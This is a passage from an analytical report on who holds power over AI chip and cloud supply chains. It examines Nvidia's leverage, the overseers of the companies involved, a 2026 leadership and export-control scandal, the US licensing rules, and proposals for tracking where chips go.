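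Nvidia examines a customer before financing its data centre. Kress told analysts in November 2026 that Nvidia looks "very deeply" at the company, the strength of its plans and everything its data centre will need, according to Osmonbekov. Any careful lender would do the same, but Nvidia, unlike most lenders, also sells the borrower its most important input.

To decide who will use chips soonest, Nvidia has to find out when each customer's data center will be finished and have power. A large cloud company can learn a lot about the AI developers that rent from it, including how much computing they use and when they want more. If it also develops models, some of those customers are its competitors.

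Such knowledge makes leverage easier to use. A supplier that has seen a buyer's construction schedule and loan terms can estimate much better what the buyer would lose by going without, and therefore how much it can demand. It may also see early signs that the buyer is looking for another supplier. According to Akimitsu, Farrell and Newman's research on governments distinguishes the power to gather information from a network, which they call the panopticon effect, from the power to cut others off. The same distinction applies to companies. Collecting this information doesn't mean Nvidia has misused it, but a customer would find misuse very hard to detect.

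### The limits of leverage

A supplier's threat to withhold chips works only if the buyer believes the supplier would carry it out. When chips are plentiful, refusing a $10 million order costs Nvidia about $7.5 million in gross profit. During a shortage, the next customer in the queue takes the chips, so refusing costs Nvidia almost nothing. A shortage also raises the buyer's loss from being refused, so a supplier's power can grow quickly even if its market share stays the same.

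Nvidia takes a bigger risk if it threatens its largest buyers, because it can't easily replace their orders. In July 2026 five direct customers owed 70 per cent of the $63.1 billion Nvidia was waiting to collect, according to FXStreet (2026). Some of these customers may be server makers that build for others, so the figure doesn't show exactly whose orders Nvidia depends on. Nvidia also depends on its suppliers, and Kress has offered capital to those that want to expand.

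The negotiations over ASML between 2022 and 2024 show how little leverage even a monopoly may give. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the generation before EUV. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, insisted that "the Americans need us too". Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both countries to find out whether that dependence had made any difference.

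The United States restricted its own chip toolmakers in October 2022, before the Dutch had agreed to anything, and one official called this a "down payment". Dylan concludes that the United States would not have adopted these controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking. ASML kept shipping DUV machines to China for months after the deal, but Dylan concludes that the two governments had settled the timetable in advance. The Dutch government revoked some of the later licences after American officials complained.

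The US government could also have claimed authority over ASML's machines from the start, because they contain American technology. When Dylan asked why it had waited, the former officials mainly cited their commitment to working with allies, and none of the Americans mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

These interviews are useful evidence because the interviewees took part in the talks. But the post previews a paper that is not yet published, and former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as a choice. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold EUV machines, so the interviews show only that Washington wasn't worried about such a threat, not that it would have failed.

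Dylan's explanation for the lack of worry is convincing, though. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and relies on chips that American companies design. If the Netherlands had cut off supplies, the United States could have done the same to ASML, and could then have extended its retaliation to finance or defence. Dylan argues that a smaller country has real leverage only if the larger one cannot easily replace the input, the larger one would lose more from a cut-off, and the smaller one could survive the retaliation. ASML easily meets the first condition, but the Netherlands probably does not meet the other two. The same reasoning suggests that a memory maker would hesitate to cut off Nvidia.

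Buyers can also look for substitutes, and a threat gives them a reason to. Some American officials worried that if they used their authority over foreign machines too freely, allies would redesign the machines without American parts. The search for a substitute for EUV has gone badly so far. Canon has spent years on nanoimprint lithography, which stamps circuit patterns onto a wafer instead of printing them with light, but it still lacks stamps that survive repeated use at such a small scale.

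China's gallium should be easier to replace. Aluminium producers already process ore that contains gallium, and according to one assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing ore streams could supply five times current production. The obstacle is cost. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. A new producer would face the same risk, because China could lower its price again once the plant was running.

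## Who can hold private chip and cloud companies to account

A customer that can't find another supplier can do little to hold its current one to account. Those who can are mostly people with legal authority over the company: its shareholders and directors, and courts, regulators and legislators outside it. They have access to different information and can impose different penalties, and few of them have any duty to the developers who need the company's chips.

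### What each overseer can do

Securities law requires a listed company to publish information for shareholders, mainly its accounts and business risks. Shareholders can question managers at the annual meeting, vote against directors, sell their shares or sue. In Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, they can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing in bad faith to monitor whether it obeys the law, though any damages go to the company. Investors also react faster than any other overseer. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31 per cent on the day in November 2026 when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Investigations related to the company's exports were still open, so investors were probably reacting more to relief about profits than to its conduct.

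Directors can read the company's internal documents, hire outside lawyers and dismiss the chief executive, but they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and they depend on managers for much of what they know. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had not disclosed to the board his relationship with an executive of a customer, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*. Dismissal is also a weaker threat when nobody is ready to take over. Huang has 60 direct reports and no chosen successor, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), so removing him would be a large risk with the shareholders' money.

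Customers know their own prices and delivery dates but rarely anyone else's, so they can't easily tell whether a supplier has put other customers ahead of them. A customer with a contract can sue over a late delivery. A very large customer can also bargain for better terms, but only for itself, and in a shortage, delivering to it earlier means delivering to someone else later. Buying shares in the supplier doesn't necessarily bring control either. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to buy a combined 23 per cent of ASML to help pay for new lithography machines, but those shares came without ordinary voting rights.

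Courts can find out more than any of these, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and make its managers testify under oath. The judge can then award damages or stop a practice. But a court can act only when someone with a legal claim brings a case, and a start-up that Nvidia declines to supply may have no claim. Courts are also slow. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with sending about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a front company. Liaw's trial will not start until March 2027, according to NDTV Profit. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which calls itself a victim, and did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

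A regulator can act without waiting for a lawsuit, but only in the field the law gives it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, so it checks whether Nvidia's accounts and disclosures are reliable. The Commerce Department enforces export controls and can penalise companies that break them. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, which ties enforcement to the president's priorities. No American regulator is responsible for checking whether Nvidia shares out scarce chips fairly. The Justice Department's antitrust officials, who are reportedly investigating the company, come closest.

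Congress can ask about the widest range of subjects. Its committees can compel testimony, publish what they learn and propose new laws, but they can't fine a company or convict anyone. Members answer to American voters, and the majority party largely decides whom to call and when. In December 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors, and the Democrats, who were excluded, called for public testimony (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). In June 2026 the committee invited him to a public hearing on export controls and Nvidia's business in China, and asked him to confirm that he would attend (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Unlike a subpoena, the invitation allowed him to decline.

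### Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Google compared

These overseers have more power over some firms than others because of differences in ownership and company law. The shareholdings in the table come from the companies' annual reports for 2024. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, represents the cloud companies. Its parent company is Alphabet.

| | Nvidia | TSMC | ASML | Google (Alphabet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
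| Who can remove the chief executive | Board of directors | Board of directors | Supervisory board, separate from management | Board of directors |
| Who controls the shareholder vote | No single holder | No single holder | No single holder | Two founders, with just over half the votes |
| Home government's shareholding | None disclosed | About 6%, with one board seat | None disclosed | None disclosed |
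| Securities regulator | SEC | Taiwanese regulator, and SEC for its New York listing | Dutch regulator, and SEC for its New York listing | SEC |
| Check that the others lack | None of note | A director who represents the state | Works council can recommend a third of the supervisory board | None of note |

Outside shareholders have the least influence at Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each and can together outvote everyone else, so other investors' votes are in effect advisory. At ASML, employees have a formal say in choosing the people who supervise management. Shareholders with a large enough stake in a Dutch company can also ask the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam, to order an inquiry into how the company is run.

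Taiwan's government holds six per cent of TSMC through the National Development Fund. That is far too little to outvote the private investors, but its board seat lets a government representative question managers at board meetings. The state already has legal authority over TSMC, so the shareholding probably adds more information than control. The government uses both its authority and its shareholding on behalf of Taiwan. None of the four companies reserves a board seat for its customers.

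### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's leadership crisis of November 2026 tested nearly all of these overseers at once. It began with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. Megaspeed had recorded contracts for $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware subject to American export controls on China, according to Reuters (2026). In 2024 US authorities began to investigate whether it was diverting chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

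Huang explained the ban to senators by saying that some staff at a Megaspeed data centre had not wanted visiting Nvidia employees to examine the systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Yet in November 2025, five months after the ban, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He testified that he could not remember when he learned of the ban, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

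On 8 November 2026 Nvidia's board began to investigate chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. By his own account, the relationship was going on when Nvidia stopped selling to her company, which makes the conflict of interest plain. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department had reached no conclusion in November, and the Chinese government calls the accusation groundless. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, confronted Jensen Huang and encouraged the board to act when he admitted the relationship, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive.

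Five days later the board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors. According to Nvidia's announcement, the committee will meet at least quarterly and can hire outside experts, and the company's trade compliance staff report to it as well as to the chief executive. Its chair, former Goldman Sachs executive Suzanne Nora Johnson, joined the board only in July 2026, according to Mint's *Who is Suzanne Nora Johnson?* (2026). She therefore had no part in the board's earlier oversight of Megaspeed. On the day of the announcement, board chairman Harvey Jones indicated that the company did not intend to bring Huang back.

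The board changed its mind within a week. President Donald Trump publicly urged the directors on 22 November to rehire Huang, and Vice President JD Vance contacted board members to argue for the same thing, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. On 23 November, 11 days after Huang resigned, the directors voted unanimously to rehire him. Nvidia said that discussions with Huang had satisfied the board of his candour, and that input from senior US government officials had made it confident there was no national security risk.

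It's hard to tell how much the pressure mattered. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," but he had an incentive to claim credit, and Huang denies that the president pressured the board. Nvidia's share price had also fallen steeply, which might have changed the directors' minds without pressure from Trump. Earlier, in August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over alleged security risks, then praised him days later after a meeting, according to Observer's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Caught in Bizarre Crossfire of Trump’s China Standoff* (2025). Tan had called the allegations misinformation. The president can't vote on either company's board, but both companies need the government's goodwill.

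The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist on the day of Huang's return. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce had not yet done so, and after the listing Republican Senator Pete Ricketts asked why it had taken so long, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba said its subsidiary was listed by mistake and promised to contest the listing. Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the White House, argued that Megaspeed could still get chips made abroad in some cases because the department had left out a rule covering them. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his view that the listing has little effect without that rule.

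### The congressional hearings

Leaders of two House committees questioned Huang under oath, behind closed doors, for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript of almost 300 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

Some of those gaps concerned Huang's contacts with President Trump. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported that lawmakers leaving the room said Huang had been deleting messages, including his correspondence with Trump, and had promised to preserve them in future. But in the transcript, according to KPBS, Huang said that he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any with the president. He also gave the committees a White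 House memo that, according to one lawmaker, reminded him to be "thoughtful" in his answers.

The committees also asked about Nvidia's $25 million donation towards a new White House ballroom. Huang said the White House had asked for the money and he considered it an honour to contribute. A month after the donation, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Huang testified that the two were unrelated. The timing is a good reason to ask about a connection, but it doesn't show whether there was one, particularly since Nvidia had been lobbying openly for more sales to China.

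Teter testified to the same House leaders the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter knew the answers to almost all of the same questions, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained that Teter could not give straight answers about compliance either.

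On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the opening statement of its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, who said, "We are going to find out who knew what and when they knew it." Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve every relevant record. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors about smuggling, and accused the Commerce Department of failing to enforce its own rules.

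Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but blamed companies several steps down the sales chain from Nvidia. He still did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported him saying that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. The same day, Trump criticised the senators and wrote that Congress should end its inquiry if it found nothing.

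In an SEC filing on 4 December, Nvidia reported "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, meaning gaps serious enough for a major accounting error to go unnoticed. The company wrote that senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported their relationships as company policy requires, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. Nvidia delayed its quarterly report and began to re-examine some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. It said it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts.

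### How well the overseers did

Of the four elements of accountability (explanation, questioning, judgement and consequences), questioning worked best. Within three weeks of resigning, Huang had answered questions from both parties under oath, and part of the record became public almost at once. Senators wasted some of their opportunity. According to *Jensen Huang begins with ignorance and ends with arrogance* (2026), an opinion column in The Business Times, they demanded yes-or-no answers to complicated questions, and one attacked Nvidia for selling older chips to China although American policy had allowed it. Any deleted messages are a more serious problem, because a promise to keep future records won't recover them.

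Huang's explanations were poor. Megaspeed was among Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia, it was under federal investigation, and Nvidia had stopped supplying it. A chief executive should be able to say when he learned of that, and if Huang couldn't remember, he could have checked before testifying. The total of 260 answers means little by itself, because a witness under oath is right not to guess and a chief executive can't remember every sale.

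Nobody has yet delivered a judgement based on a finished inquiry. The directors reinstated Huang while their own investigation continued, relying partly on the government's assurance that he posed no security risk. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. But Warren's questions suggested that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had interviewed Huang or his team about smuggling, according to the same column. If so, the lack of evidence was not very reassuring. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia but regard it as a witness, not a target, according to Reuters. Some senators publicly judged Huang before he had answered any questions.

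The consequences for Huang and Nvidia were mostly brief or indirect. Huang lost his post for 11 days, and the Energy Department revoked his security clearance. Nvidia's shares fell 8 per cent on 4 December, after reports that it would probably delay its accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia delays quarterly report, flags top management failures*. By then no court or regulator had announced a penalty against Nvidia over Megaspeed. The only formal sanction in the case was against Megaspeed and companies linked to it.

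Trump's role is troubling because he influenced a sanction without being accountable for it. Nvidia's directors at least have to defend their decision to shareholders. According to Khaama Press, Trump holds Nvidia shares, so he could gain from the recovery in their price. A regulator with the same shareholding would normally have to stay out of the decision. There is no proof that the shareholding motivated him, and he may have believed that the economy needed Huang.

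Several of the gravest allegations remain unproven:

- that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia's chips to China, and that anyone at Nvidia knew
- that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence or obtained secrets from Nvidia
- that the ballroom donation affected the decision on the H200
- that Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed

Teter contacted the department's investigators in August 2025 to ask about their inquiry. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to hand over the case. The New York Times found no evidence that Nvidia had succeeded in influencing the outcome, according to NDTV Profit.

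There is a good case that the system worked. The company's own lawyer confronted his boss, and within four days the directors opened an investigation and accepted the resignation of a celebrated founder. They hired independent counsel and continued the inquiry after he returned. Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, then told investors in writing that its senior managers had failed. It did all this before any court had found wrongdoing, while members of both parties questioned its chief executive. Few governments or companies elsewhere in the chip supply chain have faced anything comparable. More scrutiny may follow, as senators plan to subpoena Nvidia's directors and Warren is due to take over the committee in January.

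I find this argument strong as a defence of the board's first week, but less convincing about the year and a half before. Nvidia banned Megaspeed in June 2025, when the government was already investigating, but the Senate didn't hold its public hearing until about 18 months later, after a personal scandal had put the matter on the front pages. An oversight system that needs such a scandal will miss most export problems, because most of them won't involve one. The inquiries also mainly served legislators, who wanted to protect national security, and investors, who wanted reliable accounts. A developer who suspects that Nvidia has unfairly put a competitor ahead of it in the queue would have learned very little from them.

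How well Nvidia's new internal safeguards work will depend on who controls them. The company had operated for 33 years without a dedicated chief compliance officer. On 23 November it said that its first one would report to a committee of the board. A week later, according to WXXI News, the plan was for the officer to report to the board and to Huang, the chief executive. In a case like this one, the officer would then have to investigate someone they report to. The three directors on the export committee are also in an awkward position, because the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

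### The White House Accord

Nvidia had already promised better oversight before the crisis. On 29 September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, as the Associated Press and others reported at the time.

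Nvidia's financial reporting is a useful comparison because American law already requires internal controls, an outside auditor and a board audit committee for it. Nvidia's auditor had found that the controls worked, but the company now says its managers' lapses call that finding into question, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing*. An auditor can evidently miss a serious problem at the top of a company, even when the law requires the audit. But the law also made Nvidia disclose the problem, set a deadline for its accounts and gave investors grounds to sue if it misled them. The Accord itself imposes none of these consequences on a company that breaks it.

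The Accord could still be of some use. An honest auditor might find a weakness early, and journalists and legislators can ask a company about a specific public promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission may also act against a company that misleads consumers about its commitments. But the Accord would create accountability only if the auditor reported to someone outside the company who could act on the findings. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord, but that person would answer to him, and eight weeks after the signing he asked the board of one signatory to take back its chief executive.

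It also covers little of the supply chain. Nvidia and Google signed, but TSMC, ASML and the memory makers did not, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft, the other two leading cloud companies. Even at Nvidia, an auditor hired to assess the risks of very powerful AI might never look at who gets the chips.

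## Governments as gatekeepers

A government with legal authority over a bottleneck can stop a sale that both the supplier and the customer want. The United States does this with AI accelerators, the Netherlands with lithography machines and China with gallium. All three use export licences, so an official decides who may buy what, usually in private. This gives a licensing office as much power over a customer as any monopolist, and raises the same question of who can require it to explain its decisions.

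### Why governments can control chips

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to control than data or software. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators in a building that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A supplier can exclude a buyer by refusing to deliver chips. Officials can measure a chip's performance and write the figure into a rule. Only a few companies design and make advanced chips, so a government has few firms to supervise.

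These properties weaken once the chips leave the factory. A large data centre is easy to spot, but chips travel as ordinary freight. The danger also depends on how people use the chips, which performance figures don't measure. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal is limited because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and because some dangerous specialised models need little computing. A threshold that blocks a worrying model this year may let an equally worrying one through a few years later.

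Only governments with authority over the suppliers benefit from there being few of them. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman about finance and the internet, explains which governments these are. Global networks send most of their traffic through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch everyone who uses it (the panopticon effect) or deny some of them access (the chokepoint effect), if it has the laws and agencies to do so. Both have happened with SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

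The United States has laws for controlling chip exports and claims authority over most of the chip industry's hubs. It applies its export rules to a foreign-made chip if the chip's design or production relied on certain American technology, so it can block the sale of a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan. American officials also learn from licence applications who is buying, how much and for what purpose, even when they approve the sale.

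### A licence from threshold to penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues American export licences for AI chips. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = T × b

T is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The current rule for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. BIS reviews applications for chips below both limits case by case, if they meet its conditions. By default, it refuses applications for anything faster, including Nvidia's newer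 Blackwell chips.

Companies design chips to fit such limits. The first thresholds, in October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS also required exporters to notify it before selling chips just below the limits.

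The exporter then applies for a licence. For an H200-class chip, it must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American users. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.

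This is a rare public rule about who gets served first, but it only sets priority between American and Chinese customers, and much of the evidence comes from the exporter. BIS says it will routinely check the certificates, but it is difficult to establish whether a Chinese order delayed an American one without going through Nvidia's whole order book. The promise about production capacity covers only foundries, although memory was the scarcer input in 2026.

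BIS sends applications to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can recommend approval, conditions or refusal. If the departments disagree, an interagency Operating Committee takes the case. Its chair, a Commerce official, normally decides, but another department can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The U.S. Code allows the committee to settle disputes by majority vote for jet engine technology, commercial communication satellites and "emerging or foundational technology", but does not name AI chips.

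By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese-linked companies across 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD, which had asked for more than 3.4 million, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Approving only about a quarter of the chips requested suggests that BIS was scrutinising the applications, unless the companies had asked for more than they needed. But 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

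Chris McGuire, the former White House official, doubted that Commerce had carried out a serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. BIS responded to the published figures by pointing to the security conditions in its January rule and to its record of informing Congress.

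After a sale, American officials can visit the buyer to check whether the chips are where the licence says they should be, as they did at Megaspeed in June 2025. A visit gives good evidence about one building on one day, but it requires the host government's cooperation and enough staff.

Anyone who deliberately breaks US export rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, ban a company from exporting, or put a foreign buyer on its trade blacklist. In July 2025 the design software company Cadence pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million.

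These penalties deter only if investigators open cases and finish them. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four unnamed people familiar with BIS enforcement, who described dozens of stalled investigations into Nvidia chip exports. They blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler, and said frustrated investigators took some cases to the FBI instead. Lutnick's spokesman called any claim of interference "completely false". The sources may have grievances, but part of their account is easy to check. By CBS's count, Commerce added no company to its blacklist in the 18 months before November 2026, the longest gap in over a decade.

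### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. It would have exempted some allies, as well as small orders from universities and similar buyers, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" the day it was announced.

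In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) recounts. But the rule stayed in the regulations until the administration formally withdrew it in November 2026. Until then, exporters had to rely on an announcement that the government could have reversed at any time.

In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their Chinese revenue from high-end chips in return for export licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the licences are issued, forbids fees for licence applications. The government could call the payment voluntary, but a company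 that needs a licence has little freedom to refuse. Nvidia and AMD, the companies most likely to challenge the payment in court, had agreed to it.

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200 to China and raised the government's share to 25 per cent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). This time the government has a better legal basis for taking its share, because the chips pass through American territory on their way to China, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026). It collects the money as an import tariff. The January rule fits this arrangement because it limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States and requires testing there, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory has to enter the country first.

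A revenue share gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Even if the tariff had applied to the full price of every chip, the government would have received only about $600 million, too little to matter much to the federal budget. The larger problem is justifying the payment, because if an H200 would strengthen the Chinese military, it would do so whether or not Washington took a quarter of the price. The best defence of the payment is that it gives the public part of the profit from a monopoly, but that is a reason to tax Nvidia on all its sales, not only those to China.

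Few of these chips reached mainland China at first, because the Chinese government also controlled the trade. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. Beijing required most of each company's US-approved allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

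In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters figure cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026). If all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's sales had come from those chips, each would have cost $4,000, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters or has not yet counted them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

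On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent chips in countries such as Malaysia when they could not import them. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

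In early December 2026, the main rules were:

- BIS presumes it will refuse to license Blackwell and newer chips for China, and reviews H200-class chips case by case.
- Data centres abroad that already rent significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences for advanced chips, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and its supplier reports every month. The rule also sets licence terms for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.
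- Foundries need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as approved or authorised.

The foundry rule also affects chip designers outside China. Designers based outside a group of favoured countries, including those in Israel, cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent B300s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

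### Tracing chips and checking cloud customers

Export controls depend on officials knowing where chips are and who is using them. In most cases of illegal diversion, a buyer who can lawfully receive chips passes them, or access to them, to someone who cannot. Governments and companies can look for this by checking where the hardware is or who is using it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), this could mean inspecting the site, taking a sworn statement from the company, or having the chip send a signal. An inspection gives the strongest evidence but is expensive. A sworn statement costs little but is only as reliable as the company is honest, although prosecutors could bring charges over a false one. The Center for Security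 and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that signals would be the cheapest method.

The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be, because data cannot travel faster than light and covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later, the message travelled for at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. Slow equipment on the route lengthens the delay, so a late reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. A missing reply proves even less, because the chip may be broken, switched off or still in its box.

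Even with a small error rate, most of the system's alarms could be false. Suppose a million chips are abroad, 1 per cent of them are in the wrong country, and the system detects 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9,500 diverted chips and 19,800 legitimate ones, so about two out of three alarms would be false. Investigators could improve on this by concentrating on sites where the system flags hundreds of chips at once. But if BIS automatically suspended deliveries after each alarm, most of the customers it punished would be innocent.

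How much privacy customers lose depends on the design. A distance check only has to confirm that a chip is outside China, without giving its address. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres and can show which country the chips are in. This data could reveal how busy a developer's machines are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that specialist AI clouds outside the United States would have to adopt the software, and that it could support American government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

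Nvidia had been less forthcoming before. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, described the bill's requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He admits that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not answer questions about his account, but its later decision to require the software makes the account more believable.

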